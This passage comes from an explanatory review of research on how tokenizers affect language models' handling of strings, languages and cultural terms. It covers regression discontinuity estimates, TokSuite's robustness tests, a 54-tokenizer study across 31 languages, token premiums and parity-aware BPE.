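where $r_v$ is the string's position in the list, $W_v$ is 1 if it has a token and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta_v$ is random error. The slope $\beta$ captures the gradual change in predictability along the list, and $\psi$ is the size of the jump. Suppose log-probability falls by 0.1 nats for every 1,000 positions, and the average string with a token comes 2,500 positions before the average string without one. A plain comparison of the two groups would then overstate the effect by 0.25 nats, which the slope removes.

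The design assumes that if every string had a token, or none did, the average log-probability would change smoothly along the list, with no jump at position 32,000 (the *continuity assumption*). This is plausible because counts fall gradually along the list and nothing about English changes at that position.

If the vocabulary has tokens for both "he" and "hello", the "hello" token affects how often "he" appears in the tokenized text. To avoid this effect, Lesci and colleagues left out strings that were part of longer tokens.

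They also checked that the result didn't depend on the details of the fit. The estimate was unstable with windows smaller than 500 strings, but became stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Fitting curves instead of a straight line gave similar answers.

The method requires knowing which strings would have been added to the tokenizer's vocabulary next, and developers rarely publish this. Even for OLMo, whose training text is public, Lesci and colleagues say the information is typically missing, so they built their own tokenizers and trained their own models.

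### How large the effect is

The main model had 57 million parameters, excluding its token vectors, and was trained on MiniPile, a 6-gigabyte text collection. At the cutoff, strings with a token had an average log-probability of −7.72 (a probability of about 1 in 2,250), and strings without one had −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000). This gap of 2.88 nats means that having a token made a string more than 17 times as probable.

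That ratio compares averages of logarithms, so it doesn't mean the model would write the strings 17 times as often. Suppose a string is equally probable in ten contexts, and splitting it lowers its log-probability by 10 nats in one of them and changes nothing in the other nine. The average log-probability falls by 1 nat, which looks like a 2.7-fold drop, but the model would write the string only about 10% less often. The effect probably does vary between contexts, since Lesci and colleagues found that log-probabilities varied much more across contexts for strings without their own token.

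The effect was smaller in larger models. In a model with 850 million parameters it was around 1 nat, which still makes a string about 2.7 times as probable when it has its own token. But a 340-million-parameter model gave nearly the same result, so the effect doesn't seem to shrink steadily as models grow. Three sizes are too few to predict the effect in today's leading models, which are far larger.

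The effect started out large, as the calculation for an untrained model predicts, and fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps. It then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000. This growth is surprising because a model should get closer to a perfect model as it improves, and a perfect model would not show the effect.

Repeated text may be part of the explanation. The training settings imply about 13 billion tokens, but 6 gigabytes of English is about 1.5 billion, so the model must have been trained on the same documents about nine times. A model can memorise the contexts where a string appears without learning to predict it in new ones, although it isn't obvious why this would hurt split strings more than single-token ones.

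The effect was about the same with vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but smaller with 8,000. Lesci and colleagues suggest that strings near the 8,000 cutoff are more common, so the model is trained on them more often even when they are split.

The tokenization algorithm made little difference. WordPiece gave 2.51 nats, compared with 2.88 for byte-pair encoding. A hybrid of the two gave a similar result. It used byte-pair encoding's vocabulary but split text as WordPiece does, always taking the longest matching token.

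### The probability of a string and its meaning

The finding that a string is easier to predict when it has its own token is compatible with Naous and Xu's finding that models recognise Arab place names worst when the whole name is one token, because the two concern different abilities. Lesci and colleagues measured how much probability a model assigns to a string of characters, whatever the string means. In the Arabic tests, the string was already in the text, and the model had to identify it as a place.

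The village Djedida's name is the Arabic word for "new". Suppose one occurrence of the word in 10,000 refers to the village, and giving the word its own token raises its log-probability by 1 nat in the other 9,999 contexts but lowers it by 5 nats in that one. The average still rises by 0.9994 nats, so the token helps by Lesci and colleagues' measure, even though the model has become much worse at predicting the village's name.

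Multiple-choice questions show the same distinction. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the surprise of a correct answer into two parts:

$$-\ln p(\text{correct}) = -\ln p(\text{any option}) - \ln p(\text{correct} \mid \text{any option})$$

The first part is the loss from probability the model gives to text other than the listed options, and the second is the loss from probability it gives to the wrong options. If a new tokenizer makes all four options three times as probable, the log-probability of the correct answer rises by 1.1 nats, but the model still chooses the same option.

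Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts in 49 trained models from two collections designed to compare tokenizers. In all 16 combinations of benchmark, scoring method and collection, the first part accounted for most of the difference between tokenizers, although the result was uncertain for one benchmark. A tokenizer can therefore change the probability of text considerably without much effect on which answer a model picks. But these models were weak, and did no better than chance when they had to answer with an option's letter.

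The two results also concern words in different parts of the vocabulary. A place name that is also an everyday Arabic word is likely to enter the vocabulary early, far from the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues' estimate applies to strings that only just got a token or only just missed one.

None of this shows that single tokens cause the errors in Arabic, because one-token names are also more often ambiguous. A regression discontinuity design could test whether they do by measuring recognition instead of log-probability. Researchers would train several Arabic models with the vocabulary cut at different points, then compare place names just inside and just outside each cutoff. They would need several cutoffs because few ambiguous place names are likely to fall near any single one.

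### Dishes and names that compete with common words

The causal estimate is more directly relevant to tests of preference. In a gap-filling test, a model chooses between strings by their probability, so having its own token can help a dish get chosen. Suppose a model would give majboos a probability of 0.4% and lasagna 0.2% if both had their own tokens. If the tokenizer splits only majboos and this lowers its log-probability by 1 nat, its probability falls to about 0.15% and the model chooses lasagna. This applies to Camellia, which multiplies the probabilities of an entity's tokens, but not to CAMeL, which averages them.

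A dish without its own token might also appear less often when a model writes freely. But the lack of a token can explain only part of why OLMo wrote "shirt" so much more often than "cheongsam". Even a 17-fold effect would be small next to the roughly thousandfold difference in frequency between generic and culturally specific garments.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that tokenization bias could make models less likely to produce text in low-resource languages, whose words take more tokens. The effect probably matters most when a split word and an unsplit word could fill the same place, such as when an English sentence could end with either the name of a Tamil dish or "pizza". In a Tamil sentence, most of the alternatives are also Tamil words, which the tokenizer may split just as much.

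Lesci and colleagues studied only small models trained on English, so applying any of this to cultural words is an inference. Their estimate is also an average over thousands of strings, including fragments of words, so it doesn't give the effect for any particular dish or name.

The comparison is also mostly between one token and two. Each merge joins two existing tokens, so a string that narrowly misses the cutoff usually splits into two pieces. The loss may be larger for words that split into many pieces, as Amharic words often do, but the experiments didn't test this.

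Lesci and colleagues think the estimate may hold further from the cutoff, because log-probability hardly changed along the list within their window. But this shows only that strings at nearby positions are about equally predictable. The similar results for vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens are better evidence that the effect extends to rarer strings. The smaller effect at 8,000 suggests that common words benefit less.

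### Adding thousands of tokens at once

In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained English models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. They found that larger vocabularies generally made rare words harder to predict, even though giving a string its own token can make that string more probable. The table shows the average surprise per word, in nats, for models trained on the same 10-billion-token sample. Lower is better.

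| Model and words | 24,000 tokens | 196,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, rarest 20,000 words | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| 450 million parameters, rarest 20,000 words | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| 450 million parameters, commonest 2,500 words | 3.77 | 3.68 |

The larger vocabulary slightly improved predictions of common words and made predictions of rare ones much worse. Nearly all the common words already had their own tokens in the smaller vocabulary, so getting a token can't explain their improvement. The overall score still improved, because the 2,500 most common words make up about three-quarters of the text.

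This is compatible with Lesci and colleagues' result because they compared strings within one model, while Chung and Kim changed the vocabulary for every word at once. Each new token makes the pieces that used to form it less frequent. If "teapot" and "flowerpot" get their own tokens, the token "pot" appears less often in training, which may make the model worse at rarer words that still use it. A word can therefore benefit from its own token while the many other new tokens make it harder to predict.

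No published study seems to have repeated the regression discontinuity estimate in another language or in a model with more than a billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from Meister and colleagues, who trained 1.27-billion-parameter models on 31 languages. In one experiment, they gave Tamil the largest share of the tokenizer's training text, although it made up less than 0.1% of the model's training text. The tokenizer then used 38% as many tokens per Tamil word as before, but Tamil's bits per byte rose by 0.267, the largest increase of any language.

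Meister and colleagues looked for the cause of the increase. Training on each document only once, instead of two to three times, roughly halved the increase, to 0.139. Very rare tokens were harder to predict, but they accounted for at most 13.6% of the increase. Even Tamil strings that had the same token in both vocabularies and occurred about equally often in training took 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer.

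Adding so many Tamil tokens evidently affected how well the model predicted Tamil as a whole, including strings whose tokens hadn't changed. The gain Lesci and colleagues measured for one string therefore can't simply be added up over a language's vocabulary. To find out whether more Tamil tokens would help, a developer has to train a model with them.

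## Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Two research teams, with one member in common, have trained sets of models that share an architecture and a training mixture but have different tokenizers. This takes far more compute than comparing strings on either side of a vocabulary cutoff, but it shows how a whole vocabulary affects a model's handling of a whole language.

Altıntaş and colleagues released the smaller set, TokSuite, in December 2025. It has 14 models of about a billion parameters, each with an existing tokenizer such as GPT-2's, GPT-4o's or Gemma 2's. The "GPT-4o model" in TokSuite is a small new model that shares only its tokenizer with GPT-4o.

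All 14 models were trained on the same mixture of data, with 40% of the tokens in English and 15% each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. They also had the same random starting values, because different values lead to slightly different models. The team combined all the vocabularies into one list and drew one random vector for each entry. If two tokenizers have a token for "tea", that token starts with the same vector in both models.

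### Turkish keyboards, Farsi vowels and Pinyin

The team wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many legs a cow has and what the capital of Japan is, and kept only those that most of the models got right. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and then rewrote them the way people really type. With some extra questions on mathematics and science, the benchmark has about 4,900 items.

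The main measure is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when the writing changes:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original questions} - \text{accuracy on rewritten questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}$$

A model that gets 80% of the original questions right and 60% of the rewritten ones has a loss of 25%. The table shows seven of the models. The last column averages all the tests, including some on scientific notation and decorative lettering.

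| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Accuracy on original questions (%) | Loss: Turkish on an English keyboard (%) | Loss: Farsi with vowel marks (%) | Loss: Chinese in Pinyin (%) | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76 | −4 | 21 | 58 | 17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 80 | 13 | 42 | 46 | 22 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 83 | 21 | 33 | 48 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 85 | 22 | 47 | 67 | 24 |
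| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 84 | 30 | 42 | 67 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 86 | 24 | 43 | 52 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87 | 24 | 60 | 66 | 26 |
| All 14 models | | 84 | 16 | 41 | 60 | 24 |

People typing Turkish on an English keyboard use "s" for "ş" and "i" for "ı" because the keyboard lacks the Turkish letters. Turkish readers hardly notice, but models lost an average of 16% of their accuracy on questions typed this way. The TokenMonster model did slightly better on these questions than on the originals, but with only 40 originals per language, the gain amounts to about one more right answer.

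Farsi writers usually leave out short vowels. The word کتاب (*ketāb*, "book") shows only the letters for k, t, ā and b. Adding the optional mark for "e" puts an extra character after the k, so a tokenizer that has a single token for the plain spelling can't use that token. The average loss was 41%.

Pinyin is the standard way to write Chinese in Latin letters. In this test, the questions and answers were in Pinyin without tone marks. The model with GPT-4o's tokenizer got 90% of the original Chinese questions right but lost 67% of that accuracy in Pinyin, which left it at about 30%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing. Every model lost at least 46%. The main reason is probably that the training text contains little Pinyin, so the models had little chance to learn it whatever their vocabulary. Adding tone marks, which distinguish *mā* ("mother") from *mǎ* ("horse"), reduced the average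 loss to 49%.

Accuracy in Farsi also fell sharply on other tests. It fell by 55% when the text was written in Latin letters and by 43% when it was typed on an Arabic keyboard, which produces different characters for "k" and "y" that look almost the same as the Farsi ones. Writing Chinese in traditional instead of simplified characters lowered accuracy by only 11%, and typing Italian on an English keyboard lowered it by 18%. Regional dialects lowered accuracy by 30% in Farsi, 15% in Turkish and 12% in Italian.

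English has an advantage over Turkish and Farsi, but not over every language, when a text contains typos from hitting a neighbouring key. Altıntaş and colleagues report that these typos caused a loss of 18% in English and Italian, 19% in Chinese, 24% in Turkish and 26% in Farsi. For noise overall, including scanning errors, they report a loss of 15% in English and 21% in the other languages. This comparison is less fair because the two figures cover different kinds of noise, and the Chinese tests include Pinyin without spaces, which alone caused a loss of 53%.

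### Why ByT5 and TokenMonster hold up

ByT5's tokenizer turns text into bytes, so a small change in spelling changes only a few tokens. Llama 3.2's tokenizer, by contrast, normally splits the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("number of days") into the two words "gün" and "sayısı". If the space comes one letter too late, as in *güns ayısı*, it produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı" instead. Two of these are unrelated Turkish words, since *ay* means "moon" or "month" and *ısı* means "heat". ByT5 produces the same 13 bytes for both spellings, with two adjacent bytes swapped.

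ByT5 had the smallest loss on English spelling and grammar errors (4%) and on Pinyin, but it did no better than average on Farsi vowel marks. Each mark adds two bytes in the middle of a word, and splitting text into bytes doesn't help if the model has rarely seen those bytes there.

TokenMonster is harder to explain, because its developer built its vocabulary from English text alone. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and never considers an alternative split. TokenMonster follows up to six possible splits at a time, according to its documentation. It also writes capitals with a separate marker token, so "hello" and "Hello" can share a word token. Gemma 2's vocabulary has separate entries for the two. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that this consistency makes the model less sensitive to changes in writing.

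The Turkish result may have a simpler cause. TokenMonster breaks accented letters into a plain letter and an accent before it splits the text, so "ş" becomes "s" plus a cedilla. Typing "s" instead of "ş" therefore drops the cedilla but leaves the rest of the word the same. Most of the other tokenizers treat "ş" and "s" as unrelated characters.

In Farsi and Chinese, TokenMonster is close to a byte tokenizer because its English vocabulary has almost no useful tokens for either script. It uses 7.74 tokens per Farsi word, compared with 7.72 for ByT5. Yet when the Farsi questions had vowel marks, the TokenMonster model's performance dropped only half as much as the ByT5 model's, so the number of tokens per word can't fully explain the drop.

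Relative losses also make weak models look better. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions and ByT5's the second lowest. Applying each model's average loss to its original accuracy gives an accuracy on rewritten questions of roughly 63% for TokenMonster, 62% for ByT5 and 64% for Gemma 2, so the three are about level. TokenMonster does lead on Turkish keyboards, with about 81% by the same calculation, compared with about 59% for Gemma 2.

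Altıntaş and colleagues produced an even clearer example when they converted Gemma 2's token probabilities into byte probabilities. The model's average loss fell from 26% to 17%, the same as TokenMonster's, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so a user would have been better off without the conversion.

Many of the differences between tokenizers are also too small to mean much. When the team trained the Llama 3.2 model from three different sets of starting values, the average losses were 24%, 26% and 27%. TokenMonster's 17% is clearly outside that range, but a gap of two or three points between other tokenizers could easily be due to chance.

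### Equal tokens, unequal text

Each of the 14 models was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a token covers much more text in some vocabularies than in others. ByT5's tokens are one byte each, so the model with its tokenizer was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text. Gemma 2's tokens average 4.7 bytes, so the model with its tokenizer was trained on 471 gigabytes. The total was 216 gigabytes with TokenMonster's tokenizer, 264 with GPT-2's and 467 with GPT-4o's.

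Replacing one ready-made tokenizer with another therefore changes $D$ and $S$ and, if the token budget is fixed, how much of the training text $M$ the model reads. The ByT5 model may have low accuracy on the original questions because it read about a fifth as much text as the Gemma 2 model, not because it has difficulty with bytes.

If every model were trained on the same text, ByT5 would need 4.7 times as many tokens as Gemma 2, and so many more training steps and much more computation. Altıntaş and colleagues consider this worse than training the models on different amounts of text, because the length of training strongly affects a model's performance. Developers usually work within a fixed computing budget, so a model with an inefficient tokenizer would normally train on less text, which is a disadvantage. But an experiment that includes this disadvantage can't isolate the effect of how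 a tokenizer splits text.

To check, the team retrained four models on the same text. Comma, a tokenizer built on openly licensed text, split it into 170 billion tokens, while Gemma 2's tokenizer split it into 100 billion.

| Tokenizer | Average loss, equal tokens (%) | Average loss, equal text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 26 | 23 |
| Qwen 3 | 26 | 25 |

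Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain the differences in robustness. When four of the models were trained on equal amounts of text, their losses stayed at about the same level, but Comma's four-point advantage over the other three, the only clear difference within the group, disappeared. More importantly, the group didn't include ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models were trained on the least text and whose robustness is the most surprising result.

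The team also concludes that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than a model's size or training. Size alone had little effect. Models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, all with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer and the same training, lost 26%, 26% and 22%. However, the team also tested finished models from large developers, which were trained much longer on other data. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost 11%, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer lost 26%, and both got nearly 90% of the original questions right. Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters lost 17%, compared with 26% for its TokSuite counterpart.

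The 15-point difference between the two models with Qwen's tokenizer is larger than the 10-point range across all 14 tokenizers. The finished models differ in several ways, so it's unclear which difference helped, but the tokenizer alone evidently doesn't determine a model's robustness. On Farsi vowel marks and Pinyin with tone marks, Qwen3-8B still lost 32% and Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 47%.

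### 54 tokenizers in 31 languages

Ready-made tokenizers differ in too many ways to show which part of the design matters. In an October 2026 study of 123 models, Meister and colleagues therefore built 52 tokenizers and added two ready-made ones. Nearly all have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries. The tokenizers vary in algorithm, pretokenization, text encoding and training text. One of the algorithms is parity-aware BPE, which aims to even out token counts between languages.

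For the main comparison, the team trained a model with each tokenizer, using 1.27 billion parameters and 9.2 billion training tokens per model. They measured bits per byte on translations of the same sentences in 31 languages. They also trained some models several times from different starting values, and a single language's score typically varied by 0.0023 by chance.

Many of the tokenizers differ from another in only one choice, so the team could compare 25 matched pairs. The largest change was a tokenizer-data effect: building the tokenizer on English text alone raised the average over the 31 languages by 0.039 bits per byte. Replacing BPE with Unigram raised the average by about 0.03, but the software used for Unigram is known to perform worse than the original version, so the algorithm itself may not be the cause.

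### What the 99.4% means

Across all the scores, the language accounts for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte, which leaves 0.6% for the tokenizer and everything else. The 54 models all trained on the same mixture, so the experiment can't measure how changing the amount of Tamil or German in it would affect the scores. The 99.4% figure therefore doesn't show that training data matters and tokenizers don't.

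The 99.4% covers every difference between the languages, including grammar, script and the number of bytes in a sentence, as well as their share of the training text. The same test sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali, so a model that predicted them equally well would score almost three times as many bits per byte in Chinese as in Bengali.

A small share of the variance can also hide a large effect within a language. Suppose two languages have these scores with two tokenizers:

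| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Language 2 | 1.17 | 1.23 |

The languages' averages are 0.40 and 1.20, so each lies 0.40 from the overall average of 0.80. Each single score lies 0.03 from its own language's average. The language's share of the variance is therefore

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2 + 0.03^2} = 99.4\%$$

Yet changing from tokenizer B to tokenizer A reduces the first language's bits per byte by 14%, which most developers would be delighted with.

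Meister and colleagues therefore compare tokenizers within each language. In all 31 languages, scores varied more between tokenizers than between repeated runs with the same one. The best tokenizer also differed between languages, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one.

### Languages with little training text

The choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less text in the model's training mixture. The rank correlation between a language's share of that mixture and the spread of its scores across tokenizers was −0.52. It was −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. Russian and German, with two of the largest shares, had some of the smallest spreads relative to their average scores. Chinese was an exception, with the sixth-largest share but the largest spread.

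Part of this correlation could be noise, because scores in languages with little text also varied more between repeated runs. Script is another possible cause. Whether a language uses the Latin alphabet explained 17% of the differences in spread, while the logarithm of its model-data share explained only 8%. The languages with the least text in this mixture, such as Tamil, Bengali, Hebrew and Hindi, mostly have their own scripts, and with 31 languages the team couldn't separate the effect of script from the effect of having little text.

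To test what happens when a tokenizer's builders leave out a language, the team compared tokenizers built on English only, on the six languages with the most text, on 21 languages and on all 31. Models scored worse on every language when their tokenizer left it out. The increase in bits per byte, where higher is worse, was largest for Chinese at 0.264, followed by Korean at 0.088. The average increase for the 30 languages other than English was about 0.03.

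The token budget complicates this result too. A tokenizer built without Korean splits Korean into more pieces, so the model trains on less Korean text before its budget runs out. For a typical language, the reduction was 18%. By the team's estimates of how much extra text helps, that would raise the score by less than 0.01, so most of the average increase must have another cause. Another part of the increase isn't specific to the missing language, since tokenizers with narrower coverage gave somewhat worse results overall.

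Replacing the tokenizer built on six languages with the one built on 31 improved scores in 30 languages, while the change in English was too small to distinguish from chance. Developers therefore have little reason to worry that covering Tamil or Hebrew will harm English, at least with a vocabulary of this size.

### Giving Tamil the largest share

Even if leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text harms it, adding more text in that language may not help. Meister and colleagues tested this in two ways, and both times the languages that were supposed to benefit did worse.

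The first experiment gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares of the tokenizer's training text, instead of shares in proportion to how much text each has. With all five tokenizers tested, the average score of the 15 languages with the least text worsened by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte.

Equal shares change every language at once, so the team also reversed the order of the shares, giving Tamil the largest and giving small ones to languages with a lot of training text. Everything else about the tokenizer stayed the same. For comparison, they built two tokenizers that assigned the same set of shares to languages at random. They trained the models with these tokenizers slightly longer than the original one, so that every model processed the same total amount of text.

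Bengali's score rose by 0.262 bits per byte, almost as much as Tamil's (0.267). An average Bengali test sentence is 356 bytes long, so this adds about 93 bits of surprise per sentence. Leaving out the ten languages with the least text had raised their scores by only 0.033 on average. Receiving a very large share was therefore far worse for Tamil and Bengali than being left out was, on average, for those ten languages.

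With the reversed shares, languages with less training text tended to have larger increases (a correlation of −0.59). The random assignments gave correlations of +0.08 and −0.28, neither significant. The average over all 31 languages worsened under both random assignments too, so any large departure from proportional shares seems to do some harm.

One possible reason is that the new tokenizer split Tamil into too few tokens. It used only 38% as many per word as the old one, so the model had fewer Tamil predictions to learn from during training. To test this, the team changed the training mixture so that the model saw as many Tamil tokens as the original model had. Its score was still 0.181 higher (worse) than the original model's. The old tokenizer also did better with the changed mixture, and the gap between the two tokenizers on that mixture was 0.233. The smaller number of tokens therefore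 explains little of the harm.

Repeated text explains more of the effect. All of these models had gone through their training mixture two to three times, which is common when a language has little text. The team retrained them on a larger mixture with the same composition and no repeated documents. The table shows how much the reversed shares raised each language's bits per byte.

| Language | Documents repeated | Each document once |
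|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | about 0 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Without repetition, the harm to Hebrew and Korean disappeared, and languages with less text no longer had larger increases. Chinese now had the largest increase, at 0.14, and Tamil's was about the same, even though Chinese had lost tokenizer share and Tamil had gained the most.

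Meister and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the new tokens. If a vocabulary has tokens for long Tamil strings instead of short ones, each token occurs in fewer contexts. Training on the same documents several times could then lead the model to memorise those contexts instead of learning how to use the token elsewhere. Their experiments don't test this directly. Their analysis of individual tokens showed that Tamil also became harder to predict where the tokens were common or hadn't changed, so a few badly learned tokens can't be the whole problem.

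The original mixture contained only about 17 megabytes of Tamil text, roughly as much as a dozen novels, which limits how far the result applies. A vocabulary with many Tamil tokens might work well for a model that trains on a thousand times as much Tamil. The team recommends starting with proportional shares and testing any change in each language before relying on it, but they don't claim that extra tokenizer share is always harmful.

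A related comparison also suggests that a vocabulary needs matching training text. Four of the tokenizers learned from text in a much wider range of languages than the model did. On 183 test languages that weren't in the training mixture, average scores were 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte worse with those tokenizers than with tokenizers built on the 31 languages. Their vocabularies had entries for some of these languages, but the model had no text to learn them from.

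These results cover one architecture, one model size and one vocabulary size, and most of the tokenizers had only one training run. They also measure how well a model predicts text, not how much it costs to use. With the reversed shares, a service that charges by the token would charge 62% less for the same Tamil text, even though its model predicted Tamil worse. A developer who judged the tokenizer by its token premium alone would miss the worse prediction.

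### No dishes or names in the tests

Neither study measured whether a model favours lasagna over majboos or recognises the name of an Egyptian village. TokSuite's questions are the same in every language, and most are about topics such as arithmetic, planets and capital cities. TokSuite also tried a benchmark of regional knowledge in Chinese, Italian and Turkish, but the models did little better than guessing, so it couldn't show any difference between tokenizers.

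Models that predict text better don't necessarily answer questions better either. Meister and colleagues gave TokSuite's questions to their own 54 models and found no relationship between accuracy and bits per byte. This is weak evidence, because the models got only 30 to 32% right in Chinese, Italian and Turkish, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Even a large change in how a model handles cultural names might not show up in bits per byte, because such names make up so little of a text. Suppose the names of local dishes account for 0.05% of the bytes, and the model averages 3 bits per byte on them. If a new tokenizer doubled that average, the overall score would rise by only 0.0015, less than the chance variation of 0.0023 between repeated runs.

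The tokenizer can therefore affect how well a small model copes with a community's way of typing and how well it predicts the community's language. No one has tested whether it also affects which foods and names the model favours. Researchers could find out using existing models, since all 54 models in the main comparison were trained on the same mixture, which includes Arabic. Naous and colleagues' gap-filling test needs only the probabilities of the words in the gap, so it works even on weak models. If some of these models favoured lasagna and others majboos, and the difference exceeded the variation between repeated runs, the training mixture couldn't be the reason. Researchers would still have to check how much Arabic text each model was trained on within its token budget.

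## Tokenizers redesigned to treat languages more evenly

If tokenizers cause part of the gap between languages, a tokenizer that treats languages more evenly should narrow it. Researchers have redesigned tokenizers in several ways to do this, and each redesign also tests whether tokenizers contribute to the gap. A redesign can make a language cheaper to use without helping the model predict text or answer questions in it, so researchers need to measure these three effects separately.

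The tokenizer affects cost. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) ran professional translations of the same English news stories through seven current tokenizers. The table shows the token premium over English for five of them.

| Language | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Tekken (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
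| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Khmer needs 14.3 times as many tokens as English with Tekken but only 2.4 times with Gemma 3. The sentences and script are the same, so the difference must come from the tokenizers. Gemma's larger vocabulary leaves more room for Khmer, but Tekken does best of the five tokenizers on French and Arabic, so vocabulary size isn't the only factor.

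### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Ordinary BPE always makes the merge that saves the most tokens in the whole training text, so languages with a lot of text win most of the merges. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed only how the algorithm chooses the next merge:

1. Take a small set of sentences translated into every language, split it with the merges learned so far, and count the tokens each language needs.
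2. Pick the language that needs the most.
3. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in that language's part of the training text.
4. Merge that pair everywhere, in every language's text, and go back to step 1.

The algorithm aims to help whichever language is worst off at each point:

$$\max_{\text{merges}}\ \min_{\ell}\ \frac{\text{number of translated sentences}}{\text{tokens they need in language } \ell}$$

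In the toy corpus, "tea" occurs 60 times, "ten" 20 times and "çay" 10 times, and the tokenizer can make three merges. The words "tea" and "çay" serve as the translated text.

| Merge | Language chosen | Winning pair | tea | ten | çay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | Turkish | the two bytes of "ç" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | English (after a tie) | t + e | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Turkish | ç + a | 2 | 2 | 2 |

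All the pairs in "çay" are equally frequent, so the algorithm takes the first. The two languages are tied before the second merge, and starting with Turkish instead would lead to the same final counts. The premium of "çay" is now 1, down from 4 under ordinary BPE. However, "tea" and "ten" now take two tokens each instead of one, and the whole corpus takes 180 tokens instead of 120. Real tokenizers make over 100,000 merges, and the last ones save very few tokens, so giving some of those to other languages lengthens English text much less.

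Foroutan and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, defines it for $n$ languages as

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |c_i - c_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens that language $i$ needs for the same content and $\mu$ is the average over languages. It is 0 if every language needs the same number. In the toy corpus, ordinary BPE gives costs of 1 and 4 and a coefficient of 0.3, and the parity-aware version gives 0.

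With a vocabulary of 128,000, the coefficient across 30 real languages fell from 0.064 to 0.007, so the average difference between two languages fell from about 13% of the average token count to 1.4%. The average hardly changed, at about 36 tokens per sentence, so the languages that used to need the fewest tokens must now need more.

The inequality was small from the start because Foroutan and colleagues followed the common practice of giving extra weight to languages with little text when sampling the tokenizer's training data. Under their formula, a language with a thousandth as much text as another makes up about an eighth as much of the sample.

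The basic algorithm can also get stuck on one language. Once "çay" is a single token, no further merge can shorten it, yet Turkish might still need the most tokens. One variant therefore skips a language that has already received about twice its even share of the last 100 merges. A hybrid variant makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way, then favours the worst-off language. The hybrid's Gini coefficient was 0.015, or 0.019 when it also used the first variant's skipping rule.

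Foroutan and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each to see whether fairer token counts led to better answers. They tested only the two hybrid variants, on up to 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. Compared with ordinary BPE, accuracy with the plain hybrid was higher in 14 languages, lower in six and the same in two. Average accuracy across languages was 36.2% with the plain hybrid and 36.0% with BPE, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

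The models did about as well as guessing in Bengali and Tamil, where a benefit from the hybrid tokenizer would matter most, so the test could hardly have shown one there. In Bengali, they got 25.0% right with ordinary BPE and 23.5% with the hybrid, when guessing would score 25%. In Tamil, they got 31.3% and 32.3%, when guessing would score 31.25%. Evening out token counts did no obvious harm to accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help a stronger model.

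Results were slightly worse on bits per byte, a more sensitive measure. When Meister and colleagues replaced ordinary BPE with the basic parity-aware version, average bits per byte over 31 languages rose by 0.020, about half as much as when they built the tokenizer on English alone. The hybrid with the limit did better than the basic version by 0.008, although that comparison used different rules for splitting text into chunks. The harm fits their finding that languages with little text in the model's training data can be hurt by getting a larger share of the tokenizer's training text. Parity-aware BPE doesn't change those shares, but it gives such languages more merges.

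### Two starting tokens for every character

Parity-aware BPE compensates for the long UTF-8 codes of some scripts by giving them more merges. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, replaced UTF-8. In their encoding, every character starts as two tokens, one for its block, such as Latin or Arabic letters, and one for its position in that block. They divide large blocks, such as Chinese characters, into smaller ones. The encoding uses 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens, compared with 256 byte tokens for UTF-8.

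Before any merges, the encoding uses six tokens each for "tea" and "çay" and four for the Amharic word ሻይ. UTF-8 uses three, four and six tokens, respectively. The encoding thus removes bytes per character, one of the three ratios that make up a token premium, and leaves the other two.

Land and Arnett built tokenizers with 256,000 merges and counted tokens in 12 languages. The table gives tokens per 100 characters for five of those languages. The tokenizer in the last column also uses bytes, but it splits text into chunks by the older rules of GPT-4's tokenizer. The tokenizers in the two columns before it use GPT-4o's rules.

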